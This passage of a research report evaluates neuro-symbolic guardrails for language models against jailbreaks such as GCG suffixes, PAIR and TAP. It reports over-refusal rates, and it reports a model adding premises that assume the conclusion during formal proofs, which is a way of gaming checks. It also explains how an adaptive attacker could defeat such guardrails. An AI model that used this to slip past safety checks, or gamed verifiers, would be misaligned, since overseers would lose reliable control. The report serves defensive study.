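This is an upper bound, so less of the change may reach the output. If the other attributes are certain, and red then always means one sign and blue another, the whole 0.7 passes through and the classifier changes its answer. If the colour makes no difference to the sign, nothing passes through. The bound means that the circuit does not magnify a change. That is an advantage over conventional concept-based classifiers, whose linear layer can magnify a change if its weights are large. But attacks can still succeed. In Chen and Zhao's tests on images of five digits,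 where the classifier has to find the sum, an attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11 reduced accuracy from 99.4% to below 40%. Chen and Zhao therefore designed a second version, RNPC, that pools the weights of similar combinations.

The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, so that the system can multiply their probabilities. Only the last step, from combinations of attributes to separate attributes, needs this assumption. Without independence, two attributes could each have a probability of 0.5 before and after an attack, but always agree before it and always disagree after it. The probability of every combination would change, even though each attribute's own probability stayed the same.

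Independence here describes only how the model combines probabilities for one image, so the networks can still fail together under attack. Those in the traffic-sign classifier did, even though it multiplies its attribute probabilities as the theorem requires.

The theorem doesn't cover R²-Guard either. Its Markov logic network divides by the total weight of all worlds, so the result is no longer a plain average, and the layer can magnify a change in a detector's score. In the three-variable example with the rules c ⇒ u, d ⇒ u and d ⇒ c, and with d at 0.9, lowering c from 0.1 to 0.001 is a change of 0.099, but it reduces P(unsafe) by about 0.17, from 0.59 to 0.42. This happens because the rules make most worlds so improbable that the result depends on small differences between the remaining ones.

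### Concepts that mean the wrong thing

So far, this report has assumed that each detector recognizes the concept it is named for unless someone attacks it. Reasoning shortcuts, in which a system satisfies its rules with the wrong concepts, break that assumption even without an attacker. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

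*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the car learns only from correct decisions to stop or go, its "red light" concept may come to respond to pedestrians as well. Its decisions are still correct, because both concepts lead it to stop. The mistake surfaces when someone adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights could then drive on when a pedestrian is present. Its explanations would also mislead an inspector, as would a formal proof that it always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is true.

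The trouble comes from a symmetry in the rules. Takemura and Inoue describe a classifier that learns to read digits from only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It can satisfy all four by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by reading them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The training data don't favor the correct reading.

A designer can list the alternatives like this for a small set of rules, but the general problem is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a shortcut can check it quickly, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. Finding the smallest repair to the rules is also computationally hard.

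Shortcuts can help attackers by weakening the consistency check. If the "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians, it no longer provides evidence separate from the pedestrian concept, and a rule that compares the two may miss a conflict it was meant to expose. Reachability is one way to measure how far a set of rules allows such errors. It is the largest share of inputs on which the rules let a fixed false concept produce the attacker's chosen output.

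R²-Guard's direct rules have the same symmetry as the rule about stopping, since all 35 categories lead to "unsafe". A system that learned those categories only from safe and unsafe verdicts could mix them up freely. R²-Guard's training labels probably protect it from this better than its reasoning method does. Its detectors learned from examples people had labelled for safety, many of them by category. Those labels tie the concept "self-harm" to messages about self-harm, at least for the kinds of message in those examples. Kang and Li argue that approximate methods such as logic tensor networks are prone to shortcuts, and contrast them with R²-Guard's explicit reasoning. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* argues that a different architecture alone cannot rule shortcuts out, and that they arise when nobody trains the concepts directly. Takemura and Inoue reduced shortcuts considerably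 by tying each network output to exactly one logical statement, but no design can tell apart two readings that fit the rules and the data equally well.

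## How well did R²-Guard hold up when it was attacked?

To test their claim that rules help against jailbreaks, Kang and Li ran several published attacks on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They measured each guardrail's detection rate, which is the share of unsafe prompts it flags, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. They compared R²-Guard with single detectors and with an ensemble of the same detectors without the rules. The comparison with the ensemble gives the best evidence of what the rules contribute, because the two systems differ only in the logical layer.

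The GCG attack adds an optimised suffix to the end of a request. It is a white-box attack, so it cannot run directly against commercial services such as OpenAI's. Kang and Li therefore used suffixes made for other models. Two had worked on several chatbots, and the others targeted the chatbot Vicuna-7B, LlamaGuard and a small copy of R²-Guard. AutoDAN varies existing jailbreak prompts. PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite the request, using feedback on earlier attempts.

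| Guardrail | No attack | Suffix made for LlamaGuard | Suffix made for a copy of R²-Guard | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.824 | 0.362 | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.491 | 0.101 |
| Ensemble without rules | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.278 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 0.895 | 0.823 | 0.857 | 0.821 | 0.833 | 0.298 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.932 | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.802 | 0.848 | 0.202 |
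| R²-Guard (Markov logic) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.948 | 0.581 | 0.375 |

The circuit version of R²-Guard never differs from the Markov logic version by more than 0.006.

### Suffixes and rewrites

The suffix made for the copy of R²-Guard lowered R²-Guard's detection rate by 2.7 percentage points and the ensemble's by 22.7. The other four suffixes had no effect on R²-Guard but lowered the ensemble's detection rate by 7.1 to 19.5 points. The suffix made for LlamaGuard, one of R²-Guard's detectors, cut LlamaGuard's detection rate by more than half, yet R²-Guard still flagged every prompt. It probably helped that R²-Guard can add up moderate scores, which the ensemble cannot do.

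Rewriting attacks, by contrast, lowered R²-Guard's detection rate more than the ensemble's. PAIR lowered R²-Guard's rate by 41.9 points and the ensemble's by 32.6, while TAP lowered them by 62.5 and 60.5. R²-Guard still flagged more prompts than the ensemble, but its lead shrank from 11.7 points without an attack to 2.4 under PAIR and 9.7 under TAP, so the rules added less under rewriting. Kang and Li average their results over three runs but don't report how much the runs varied, so the 2.4-point lead could be chance.

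A guardrail that starts at 100% can fall further, so it also helps to compare proportional falls. Under PAIR, R²-Guard's rate fell by 42% of its starting value and the ensemble's by 37%. Under TAP, R²-Guard's fell by 63% and the ensemble's by 69%. Neither comparison shows an advantage close to the one R²-Guard had against suffixes.

The results for the individual detectors suggest why. AutoDAN reduced the detection rate of OpenAI's service from 0.645 to 0.068 but raised that of ToxicChat-T5 from 0.541 to 0.663, and R²-Guard still flagged 94.8% of the prompts. TAP sharply reduced the detection rates of all three detectors that have separate figures in both versions of Kang and Li's paper: ToxicChat-T5 to 0.056, OpenAI's service to 0.061 and LlamaGuard to 0.101. This would be expected if rewriting makes the detectors fail together.

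In Kang and Li's table, R²-Guard has the highest detection rate under TAP but comes third under PAIR, well behind the logic tensor network (0.848) and Nvidia's Aegis-Permissive (0.833). Kang and Li nonetheless write that its detection rate "remains much higher" than those of other models under both attacks.

But those two figures may be copying errors. Each matches, to three decimal places, the same guardrail's average over the five suffixes and AutoDAN in another of the paper's tables. No other guardrail's figures match in this way. If the two figures are wrong, the paper does not show whether R²-Guard did better or worse than these two guardrails under PAIR. The comparison with the ensemble does not depend on those figures.

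### Guns and water guns

Kang and Li respond to the poor results under rewriting by arguing that PAIR and TAP may change what a request asks for. In their example, a prompt about grabbing a gun becomes one about grabbing a water gun. A guardrail that allows the second prompt has made no mistake, so a lower detection rate would overstate how much the attacks weakened it. They call for a fairer benchmark.

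*GuardrailAgent* (2026) provides some support for this. It describes a test of a multi-stage guardrail on 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at the chatbot ChatGLM3-6B. A program paraphrased the prompts until the first stage no longer recognised them. Of the 48 that also got past the next stage, only 20 (42%) made the chatbot produce harmful content, compared with about 71% of the prompts that got past that stage with their original wording. Rewording a prompt to get it past a guardrail can evidently make it less effective. But the paraphrasing program stopped once the wording had changed enough, without checking whether the prompt still worked, whereas PAIR and TAP use feedback to refine their attempts.

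Other results suggest that many of TAP's rewrites remain recognisably harmful. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the original Llama Guard let through 46% of TAP's prompts when it checked user input. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, let through 6%, and GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before it decides, let through 7%. If most of the rewrites had been harmless, WildGuard and GuardReasoner would have raised false alarms on nearly all of them. That isn't impossible, since both had comparatively high false-alarm rates. Only 13% of TAP's prompts led the unprotected chatbot to give a fully harmful answer, but the chatbot's own safety training may largely explain why that figure is so low.

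The water-gun argument also weakens the favourable part of Kang and Li's results. If many of the rewritten prompts are harmless, flagging more of them does not make a guardrail better, and R²-Guard's lead over the ensemble under TAP is weak evidence of robustness. To settle the matter, someone would have to judge each rewritten prompt and count only those that are still harmful requests.

The guardrails also may not have faced the same rewritten prompts. Under TAP, the detection rates for OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5 add up to 0.218, but the ensemble's rate is 0.278. On the same prompts, an ensemble that takes the highest of those three scores should not flag more than its members flag in total. TAP may have refined its prompts separately against each guardrail, which would be a more demanding test but would give each guardrail a different set of prompts. The paper mentions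 "feedback from target models" without specifying which models.

### A copy in place of the original

The suffix that lowered R²-Guard's detection rate to 0.973 was the closest thing in the study to an adaptive attack, but Kang and Li optimised it against an imitation of R²-Guard rather than the real system. They made the imitation by training Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, to reproduce R²-Guard's outputs on six safety datasets.

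The imitation is a single network that estimates whether a message is safe or unsafe. It has no separate category scores and no rules, so a suffix that gets a harmful message past it won't necessarily lower R²-Guard's category scores or keep them consistent. The imitation was also trained on ordinary safety datasets, so it may not respond to optimised strings as R²-Guard does. The attack therefore tests whether a suffix transfers from one system to the other, without searching for weaknesses in R²-Guard's combination of detectors and rules.

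Transferred suffixes can be much weaker than direct ones. In Kang and Li's results, LlamaGuard dropped 21.2 points under the suffix made for the copy of R²-Guard and 46.2 points under the suffix made for LlamaGuard itself.

The gap is wider still in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and optimised suffixes directly against 15 models, including the original LlamaGuard and both versions of Aegis. A suffix of one token (a word or part of a word) got unsafe prompts past the models 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, LlamaGuard missed 99% of the prompts, Aegis-Permissive 96% and Aegis-Defensive 81%. In Kang and Li's test, where every suffix came from another model, Aegis-Permissive never missed more than 19.2%.

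The two studies used different prompts, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. A detection rate of 0.973 against a transferred suffix does not rule out a much lower rate against a direct one.

R²-Guard would not necessarily fail as badly as its detectors. Bassani and Sanchez attacked one model at a time. An attacker facing R²-Guard has to find one message that lowers the scores of several detectors at once, some of which run on servers that the attacker cannot inspect. This should be harder, but Kang and Li did not measure how much harder. The ensemble would be harder to attack for the same reason, so researchers would have to attack both systems directly to show what the rules add.

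### Which detectors were in the test?

The final version of the paper describes an ensemble that includes Aegis, but the reported figures do not fit that description. An ensemble that takes its members' highest score should flag every prompt that any member flags. This one flagged 88.3% of the unattacked prompts, while Aegis-Permissive alone flagged 89.5%. Under the suffix made for the copy of R²-Guard, the ensemble flagged 65.6% and Aegis-Permissive flagged 85.7%.

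The attack results for R²-Guard and the ensemble are also identical to those in the first version of the paper, which used only OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5. Kang and Li probably added detectors for the final version and repeated the accuracy tests but not the attacks.

If so, the ensemble and R²-Guard still used the same detectors, so the comparison between them remains valid. But the Aegis-Permissive comparison would compare R²-Guard with an outside detector rather than one of its own components. The paper would also contain no attack results for R²-Guard with its full set of detectors.

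### A test with only unsafe prompts

AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so a guardrail that blocked every message would get a detection rate of 1.000 under every attack. R²-Guard's perfect score on unattacked prompts could therefore reflect accurate detection, a tendency to flag too readily, or both. Kang and Li do not report how many harmless messages each guardrail flags at the threshold of 0.5.

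This omission matters more for R²-Guard than for most guardrails, because its direct rules can only raise the probability of "unsafe" above the detector's own score. Suppose the detectors give a message 0.1 for every one of the 35 categories in the final version and 0.2 for "unsafe". The ensemble returns its highest category score, 0.1. In R²-Guard, a direct rule of weight 5 multiplies the total value of the safe worlds by about 0.90 for each category, and 35 such factors come to about 0.026. With the direct rules alone, the result is

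P(unsafe) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.026) ≈ 0.91

The indirect rules would reduce this somewhat, but the message could still score well above 0.5. These invented numbers show that a threshold of 0.5 can be much stricter in one system than in the other.

Higher scores also make a guardrail look more stable under attack. For example, R²-Guard might score an unsafe prompt at 0.85 and the ensemble might score it at 0.60. If an attack lowers both scores by 0.20, R²-Guard still flags the prompt at 0.65, but the ensemble misses it at 0.40. An operator could also catch the prompt with the ensemble by lowering its threshold to 0.35 and accepting more false alarms.

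A lower threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In tests without attacks, R²-Guard ranked unsafe messages above harmless ones more reliably than the ensemble did, and that measure does not depend on the threshold. But the rules could improve the ranking of ordinary messages while doing little for the ranking of attacked ones.

Bassani and Sanchez show that a test with only unsafe prompts can make a guardrail look more robust than it is. They also applied each attack to 100 safe requests. Under DeepInception, a published attack that sets the request inside a fictional scene, IBM's guardrail Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe request but also flagged every safe one. It had apparently learned to recognise the attack's wording, whatever the request. When the researchers reworded the scenes, the guardrail missed between 55% and 98% of the unsafe requests.

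### What later tests found

Later benchmarks mention R²-Guard without testing it. Wang and colleagues include it in their classification of guardrails but test others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites it as a new design but tests ten other models. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark led partly by R²-Guard's designers, tests 19 guardrails on prompts based on real safety policies, but R²-Guard is not among them. The evidence on its resistance to attack therefore still comes from its designers' original study.

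The newer studies do show that ordinary guardrail models, the kind of network R²-Guard uses as detectors, are fragile. Kang and colleagues tested attacks only on unsafe prompts that five leading guardrails had all flagged, so each started with a perfect score. After the attacks, WildGuard missed 19.8% of those prompts, Aegis-Defensive 67.7% and the 5B version of Granite Guardian 92.8%. Guardrails with equal scores before an attack can differ widely after it, so R²-Guard's perfect score on unattacked AdvBench prompts is a poor guide to its robustness.

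Guardrails can also be less accurate on new prompts. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the ten models overall, judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The gap was just 6.5 points for another version of Granite Guardian. Young suspects that some models were trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder because they disguised requests as business or research tasks. In either case, a result on AdvBench, a public collection widely used in attack research, may not hold for unfamiliar requests.

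Kang and Li tested single prompts, but an attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives results for three guardrails against six families of attack. Llama Guard let through 38.7% of the attacks on average, and the other two, which examine the protected model's internal state, let through 62.3% and 77.0%. Against ActorAttack, which works over several turns, all three let through at least 98.5% of conversations. The protected model still refused most of them, and with Llama Guard in place, 16.2% of ActorAttack conversations ended in a harmful answer.

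Detectors can change their verdicts without any attacker. When a chatbot looks up documents, a guardrail may receive them along with the user's message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on user messages on average, and that most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A logical layer would receive these unstable scores as its premises. Its rules might smooth out the changes or pass them on, probably depending on whether the documents shift the scores of related categories together.

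### What a decisive test would contain

A convincing test would attack the complete guardrail, detectors and rules together, to lower its final probability of "unsafe". It would also attack the ensemble with equal effort, using an attack designed for it. If the attacker had more attempts or better information against one of the two systems, researchers could learn little about the rules from the comparison. They could avoid the problem of closed commercial detectors by building both systems from open models that they can inspect fully.

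They should also vary what the attacker knows. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested its guardrail against AI models given three levels of information, from the guardrail's general design to the exact list of requests it allows. The list helped attackers most, while knowing which model the guardrail ran on made no difference. Even when the most capable attacker had the list, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of its attacks. These results may overstate the guardrail's strength, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening messages. The equivalent information for R²-Guard is its list of rules, which a realistic attacker would have because Kang and Li have published it.

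False alarms need as much attention as misses. The simplest method is to set each system's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless messages, say 2%, and then compare their detection rates. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a good guardrail as one that minimises the sum of successful attacks and false alarms. The harmless messages should include some altered in the same way as the unsafe ones, as Bassani and Sanchez's did. Human judges would have to confirm that rewritten unsafe prompts are still harmful. The prompts should be new, and some should unfold over several turns.

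Small details of the setup can also change the results. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence whose benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text one internal part of the defence received. A stronger attack would not have exposed this problem. Researchers comparing R²-Guard with an ensemble would need to give each detector exactly the same text in both systems.

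Finally, the researchers should publish the category scores for each missed message, which Kang and Li do not. If most missed messages score low in every category, better rules of the same kind would not help, because those scores are consistent with all of them. If many score high in a narrow category but low in the broader one, the scores contained evidence that the rules did not use, and different weights or extra rules might catch those messages.

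## Is a guardrail safer when a language model decides which facts hold?

R²-Guard's scores come mostly from models trained on a fixed set of categories. In PL-Guard and several other newer designs, a general-purpose language model answers questions about the text instead. Such a model may recognise a harmful request in wording that was absent from a classifier's training data, but the attacker still controls the text it reads.

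### PL-Guard's questions

PL-Guard checks a draft reply before the user receives it. A language model reads the user's request together with the draft and considers each fact in the policy separately, such as whether the reply gives instructions for wrongdoing. PL-Guard takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word, q(True) and q(False), and rescales them:

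p = q(True) ÷ [q(True) + q(False)]

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the fact gets a probability of 0.75.

ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities, then applies the policy. One rule detects needless refusals, in which the draft refuses even though the context is harmless. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The grounding model assigned a probability of 0.867 to the refusal and 0.621 to the harmless context. ProbLog multiplies the two, as it does for independent facts, and gets 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructs the chatbot to answer. Rules about unsafe replies take priority, and if the probability for any of them exceeds 0.5, the chatbot has to refuse or rewrite.

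The test used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the same Phi-3 chatbot throughout. A separate model, Qwen3.5, assessed the replies. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts for which the chatbot gave usable harmful guidance, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that it refused or needlessly restricted.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
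| No guardrail | 22.0% (44 prompts) | 2.0% (5 prompts) |
| Policy placed in the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% (0) | 33.2% (83) |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe replies than the judge but also caused 23 more needless refusals. It may be stricter without being better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Researchers could test this by raising PL-Guard's threshold until it refused as few safe prompts as the judge, then comparing how many unsafe replies each allowed.

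It is also unclear how much the logic contributed. The judge used one broad question about the whole policy, while PL-Guard used 16 narrow ones, which may be easier to answer regardless of how the answers are combined. A version with only four facts and two rules already cut unsafe compliance to 2.0%, with 16.4% over-refusal. Increasing the number of facts from 16 to 24 changed neither rate.

XSTest is a good test of whether a system responds to the meaning of a prompt or only to alarming words, but it does not test the system against an adversary. Its prompts are fixed and predate PL-Guard, so nobody wrote them to exploit PL-Guard's facts or rules, and Chatterji and colleagues report no adaptive attack.

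An adaptive attacker may need to lower only one score to disable a rule in PL-Guard. In the main version, each of the eight rules about unsafe replies combines a fact about the request with a fact about the reply, for example that the request concerns weapons and that the reply gives steps. If both facts have a probability of 0.9, the rule reaches 0.81. If one of them falls to 0.5, the rule reaches only 0.45 and has no effect. In R²-Guard, by contrast, one high category score can be enough to flag a message.

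PL-Guard also acts on the strongest rule alone. If eight independent rules each had a probability of 0.3, the probability that at least one applied would be 0.94, but PL-Guard would use 0.3 and let the reply through. Chatterji and colleagues chose this method so that long policies would not raise constant false alarms. However, unlike R²-Guard, PL-Guard does not combine moderate pieces of evidence.

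The design favours the defender in one respect, because half of every unsafe-reply rule concerns the reply, which the attacker can influence only through the chatbot. The reply is also useful to the attacker only if it contains usable harmful content, which the grounding model can examine directly. However, the grounding model reads the attacker's request in the same prompt, and it is the same Phi-3 model that wrote the draft reply, so a request that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the grounding model.

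### Accidents and attacks

PL-Guard failed on a prompt about obtaining another person's official record. The grounding model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. ProbLog multiplied them to get 0.006 and allowed the reply, which was the correct conclusion from those probabilities. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about third parties' records and the user's authorisation. They also consider the benchmark's "unsafe" label debatable, because the reply only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

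This grounding error was accidental, since nobody had worded the prompt to cause it. An adversary searches for wordings that cause errors, so attacks can succeed often even when accidental errors are rare. Suppose the grounding step goes wrong for 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request. A user who tries 100 unrelated wordings then has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail.

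The attacks on R²-Guard provide some evidence that attackers can induce errors in language models, because TAP's rewritten prompts usually got past LlamaGuard, a fine-tuned language model. A larger model that answers one narrow question at a time might resist better, but neither these attacks nor the tests of the other guardrails in this family show whether it would.

### ShieldAgent's fixed facts

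*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), which shares two authors with R²-Guard, describes a guardrail for web agents, AI systems that browse and act on websites for a user. A language model extracts rules from policy documents, and the system groups them by the action they govern, such as deleting data or buying a product. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and plans how to check each fact they mention. It can search the agent's earlier steps, ask a small fine-tuned model a yes-or-no question, or call a moderation service.

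Each fact then becomes simply true or false, with no probability attached. A Markov logic network, of the kind R²-Guard uses, compares the probability of taking the action with that of not taking it. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets.

A single wrong fact can change ShieldAgent's decision. Suppose the only relevant rule forbids publishing private records and has a weight of 3. If the tools report that a record is private, publishing it breaks the rule, so publishing is e³, or about 20, times less probable than not publishing. The probabilities are 0.05 for publishing and 0.95 for not publishing, a difference of about −0.90, so ShieldAgent blocks the action. If the tools wrongly report that the record is not private, the rule holds whether or not the agent publishes it, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the difference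 is zero. With ε set to 0, ShieldAgent then allows the agent to publish.

ShieldAgent also has rules that relate facts about the environment to each other. Under the published formula, these rules cannot correct a wrong fact, although Chen and colleagues credit them with making the system more robust. The formula uses the tools' value for every fact in both probabilities, so a rule that mentions only those facts is either satisfied in both cases or broken in both, and cannot affect which option is more probable. R²-Guard's indirect rules can revise a doubtful score, but in ShieldAgent the tools settle every fact before the rules apply.

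Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on more than 3,000 recorded agent runs. To produce unsafe runs, they used two published attacks, one that plants misleading examples in an agent's memory and one that alters web pages. ShieldAgent correctly judged 90.4% of the runs in the memory test and 91.7% in the web-page test, compared with 82.0% and 84.8% for the best alternatives. On average, it had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and identified 90.1% of the violated rules.

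In a live test, ShieldAgent gave the web agent feedback as it worked. The share of successfully completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software development. About a third of the completed tasks on the shopping site and about half of those on GitLab still broke policy.

Both attacks were designed to make the web agent misbehave, and ShieldAgent had to detect the misbehaviour. ShieldAgent examined the altered pages as part of its evidence, so the test was harder than one on ordinary mistakes. But nobody optimised the pages to make ShieldAgent's search or yes-or-no checks return false answers. An adaptive attack would have to lead the agent into a forbidden action and also hide from ShieldAgent the facts that make the action forbidden.

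### SCOPE's training adversaries

SCOPE searches for its program of narrow questions and Python code, starting with the whole policy as one question. A strong language model runs the current program on labelled examples, traces each mistake to a badly worded question or to the code, and revises the program. Two generators, which Mazza and Levi call adversaries, then write new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the policy. One examines the whole program, while the other examines a single question and the texts it has been applied to. A teacher model labels each new example without seeing the intended label, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the two labels agree.

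SCOPE scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on its four tasks with GPT-5.4-nano answering the questions. The same model scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when given the whole policy at once. Without the generated examples, scores fell by about four to six points on three tasks and did not change on the fourth.

These adversaries look for cases in which the program misrepresents the policy, and the search then repairs the program. An attacker would instead disguise something the policy forbids until the finished program accepts it. The main evaluation uses held-out examples that people labelled and includes no such attacker. The generators could be a good starting point for one, since they already inspect the program and target individual questions.

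SCOPE's stability doesn't make it robust either. When Mazza and Levi ran one task five times, 5% to 7% of SCOPE's answers changed at least once with two open models, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when those models judged the whole task. Stable answers stop a user from getting a forbidden message through by resending it until the verdict changes, but they also mean that a disguise that works once will probably keep working.

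The code also controls what each question covers. If a question applies only to one section of a long transcript, misleading text elsewhere cannot affect the answer, but harmful content there also goes unexamined unless another question covers it.

### Rules over internal features

LLMSymGuard, which Aswal and Hudelot later renamed ConceptGuard, applies rules to sparse-autoencoder features instead of asking a language model questions. Its best rule requires eight features to be active on the same token.

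The other rules show how much the logical form matters. Blocking a prompt when any of the 134 meaningful features was active caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also 91.2% of harmless ones, so a single active feature was almost useless as evidence. The best rule caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones. Requiring all 134 features to be active caught nothing. Llama Guard 3 1B, a conventional guardrail, flagged 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot picked the settings that gave each rule the widest gap between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts it blocked. They do not describe using separate prompts to choose these settings, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

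To disguise the prompts, GPT-4.1 rewrote them from direct questions into indirect ones before they reached the guardrail. It did so without reference to the features, so this was a fixed test of rewording, not an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the best rule would only have to keep fewer than eight features active on each token to evade it.

Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compared eight detection methods on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On every model, sparse-autoencoder features detected jailbreaks less well than a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the raw activations. Designers who want rules over named features may therefore have to accept less accurate grounding than a linear probe would give them.

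Adversaries may also be able to cause errors in features like these. Promptfoo, a company that tests the security of AI systems, warns in its vulnerability catalogue that altered text can suppress harmful features or trigger them on harmless input. The warning concerns larger Llama and Gemma models and does not show how far an attack would reduce Aswal and Hudelot's detection rate.

### Sound reasoning from a wrong translation

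Some guardrails have a language model translate text into formal logic and pass the result to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Amazon sells one, called automated reasoning checks, as part of the guardrails in its Bedrock service. A sound solver's conclusions about the formulas are always correct, but it cannot check whether the formulas express what the text meant.

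Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500. The correct rule is refund > 500 ⇒ approved. If the translator reverses the inequality, the rule becomes refund < 500 ⇒ approved. The solver then checks whether the facts of each case are consistent with the rule:

| Refund | Manager approved? | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | Yes | Consistent | Consistent |
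| $300 | Yes | Consistent | Consistent |
| $300 | No | Consistent | Contradiction |
| $800 | No | Contradiction | Consistent |

Both versions of the rule accept every approved refund, so a designer who tested only approved refunds would not notice the mistake. The solver reasons correctly in every row, but under the reversed rule it accepts the unapproved $800 refund, which violates the shop's policy. The reversed rule holds vacuously for that refund because 800 is not less than 500.

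Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study translations that run without errors and produce the expected verdict, yet differ in meaning from a trusted reference. They detect the difference by using the solver in another way. Let A be the new translation and B the reference. The two are equivalent only if neither can be true while the other is false:

A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, and B ∧ ¬A is unsatisfiable

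For the reversed rule, the solver would find that an unapproved refund of $800 satisfies A and breaks B, which exposes the error.

Singh and colleagues applied this check to 950 translations that language models had produced from 197 problems. Of these, 260 (27%) were valid and gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. That share describes the benchmark and is not an error rate for Amazon's checks or any other deployed guardrail, which would handle different texts. A translation that differs from the reference is also not always wrong, since an ambiguous sentence can have more than one reasonable translation.

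A working guardrail has no reference translation for a new message. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge a translation using only the original text and the formula. Its judgment is based on the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as PL-Guard uses "True" and "False". On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.961 on the main benchmark. On six collections with unfamiliar styles of logic, its scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.964.

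A checker like this could catch many accidental errors. But it is also a neural network that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker would need wording that misleads both the translator and the checker. That may be much harder than misleading the translator alone, or only slightly harder if the two models often make the same mistakes. The tests used errors made by real translators and small deliberate edits to correct formulas, but no messages written to fool the checker.

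### Mistranslation and paraphrase

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *DO LLMs GAME FORMALIZATION?*, gave 303 English logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove an answer. When the models did both in one step, between 87% and 99% of their outputs passed Lean's checks. The researchers, helped by another language model, examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 rested on faithful translations, so mistranslation was not the main cause of wrong answers in that test.

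Separating translation from proof did not remove the problem. GPT-5 was supposed to leave the translation unchanged during the proof step, but it added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. A program can catch such additions by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation during the proof step. Its errors were already in the translation, and everything afterwards was consistent with them, so the comparison did not reveal them.

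An unfaithful translation can change only a small detail. In the single-step test, one problem referred to a design by Max, which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, and the language model checking for unfaithful translations missed the error.

These errors arose from ordinary problem statements. An attacker would probably vary the wording to fool a guardrail, and *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) provides some evidence that wording matters. Moore and Shah had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate mathematical statements into formal languages, first from the original English and then from paraphrases. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, Lean accepted 47.2% of Claude's first attempts, up from 37.5% with the original wording. With the same paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini's share fell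 from 9.7% to 7.0%.

Paraphrasing therefore changed the results but did not consistently make them worse. The models had written the paraphrases from the formal statements, which may have made some easier to translate back. The study also covers mathematics and older models, and Lean can accept a formula that has the wrong meaning. The study matters for guardrails because an attacker can keep whichever wording produces a useful error rather than rely on the average paraphrase.

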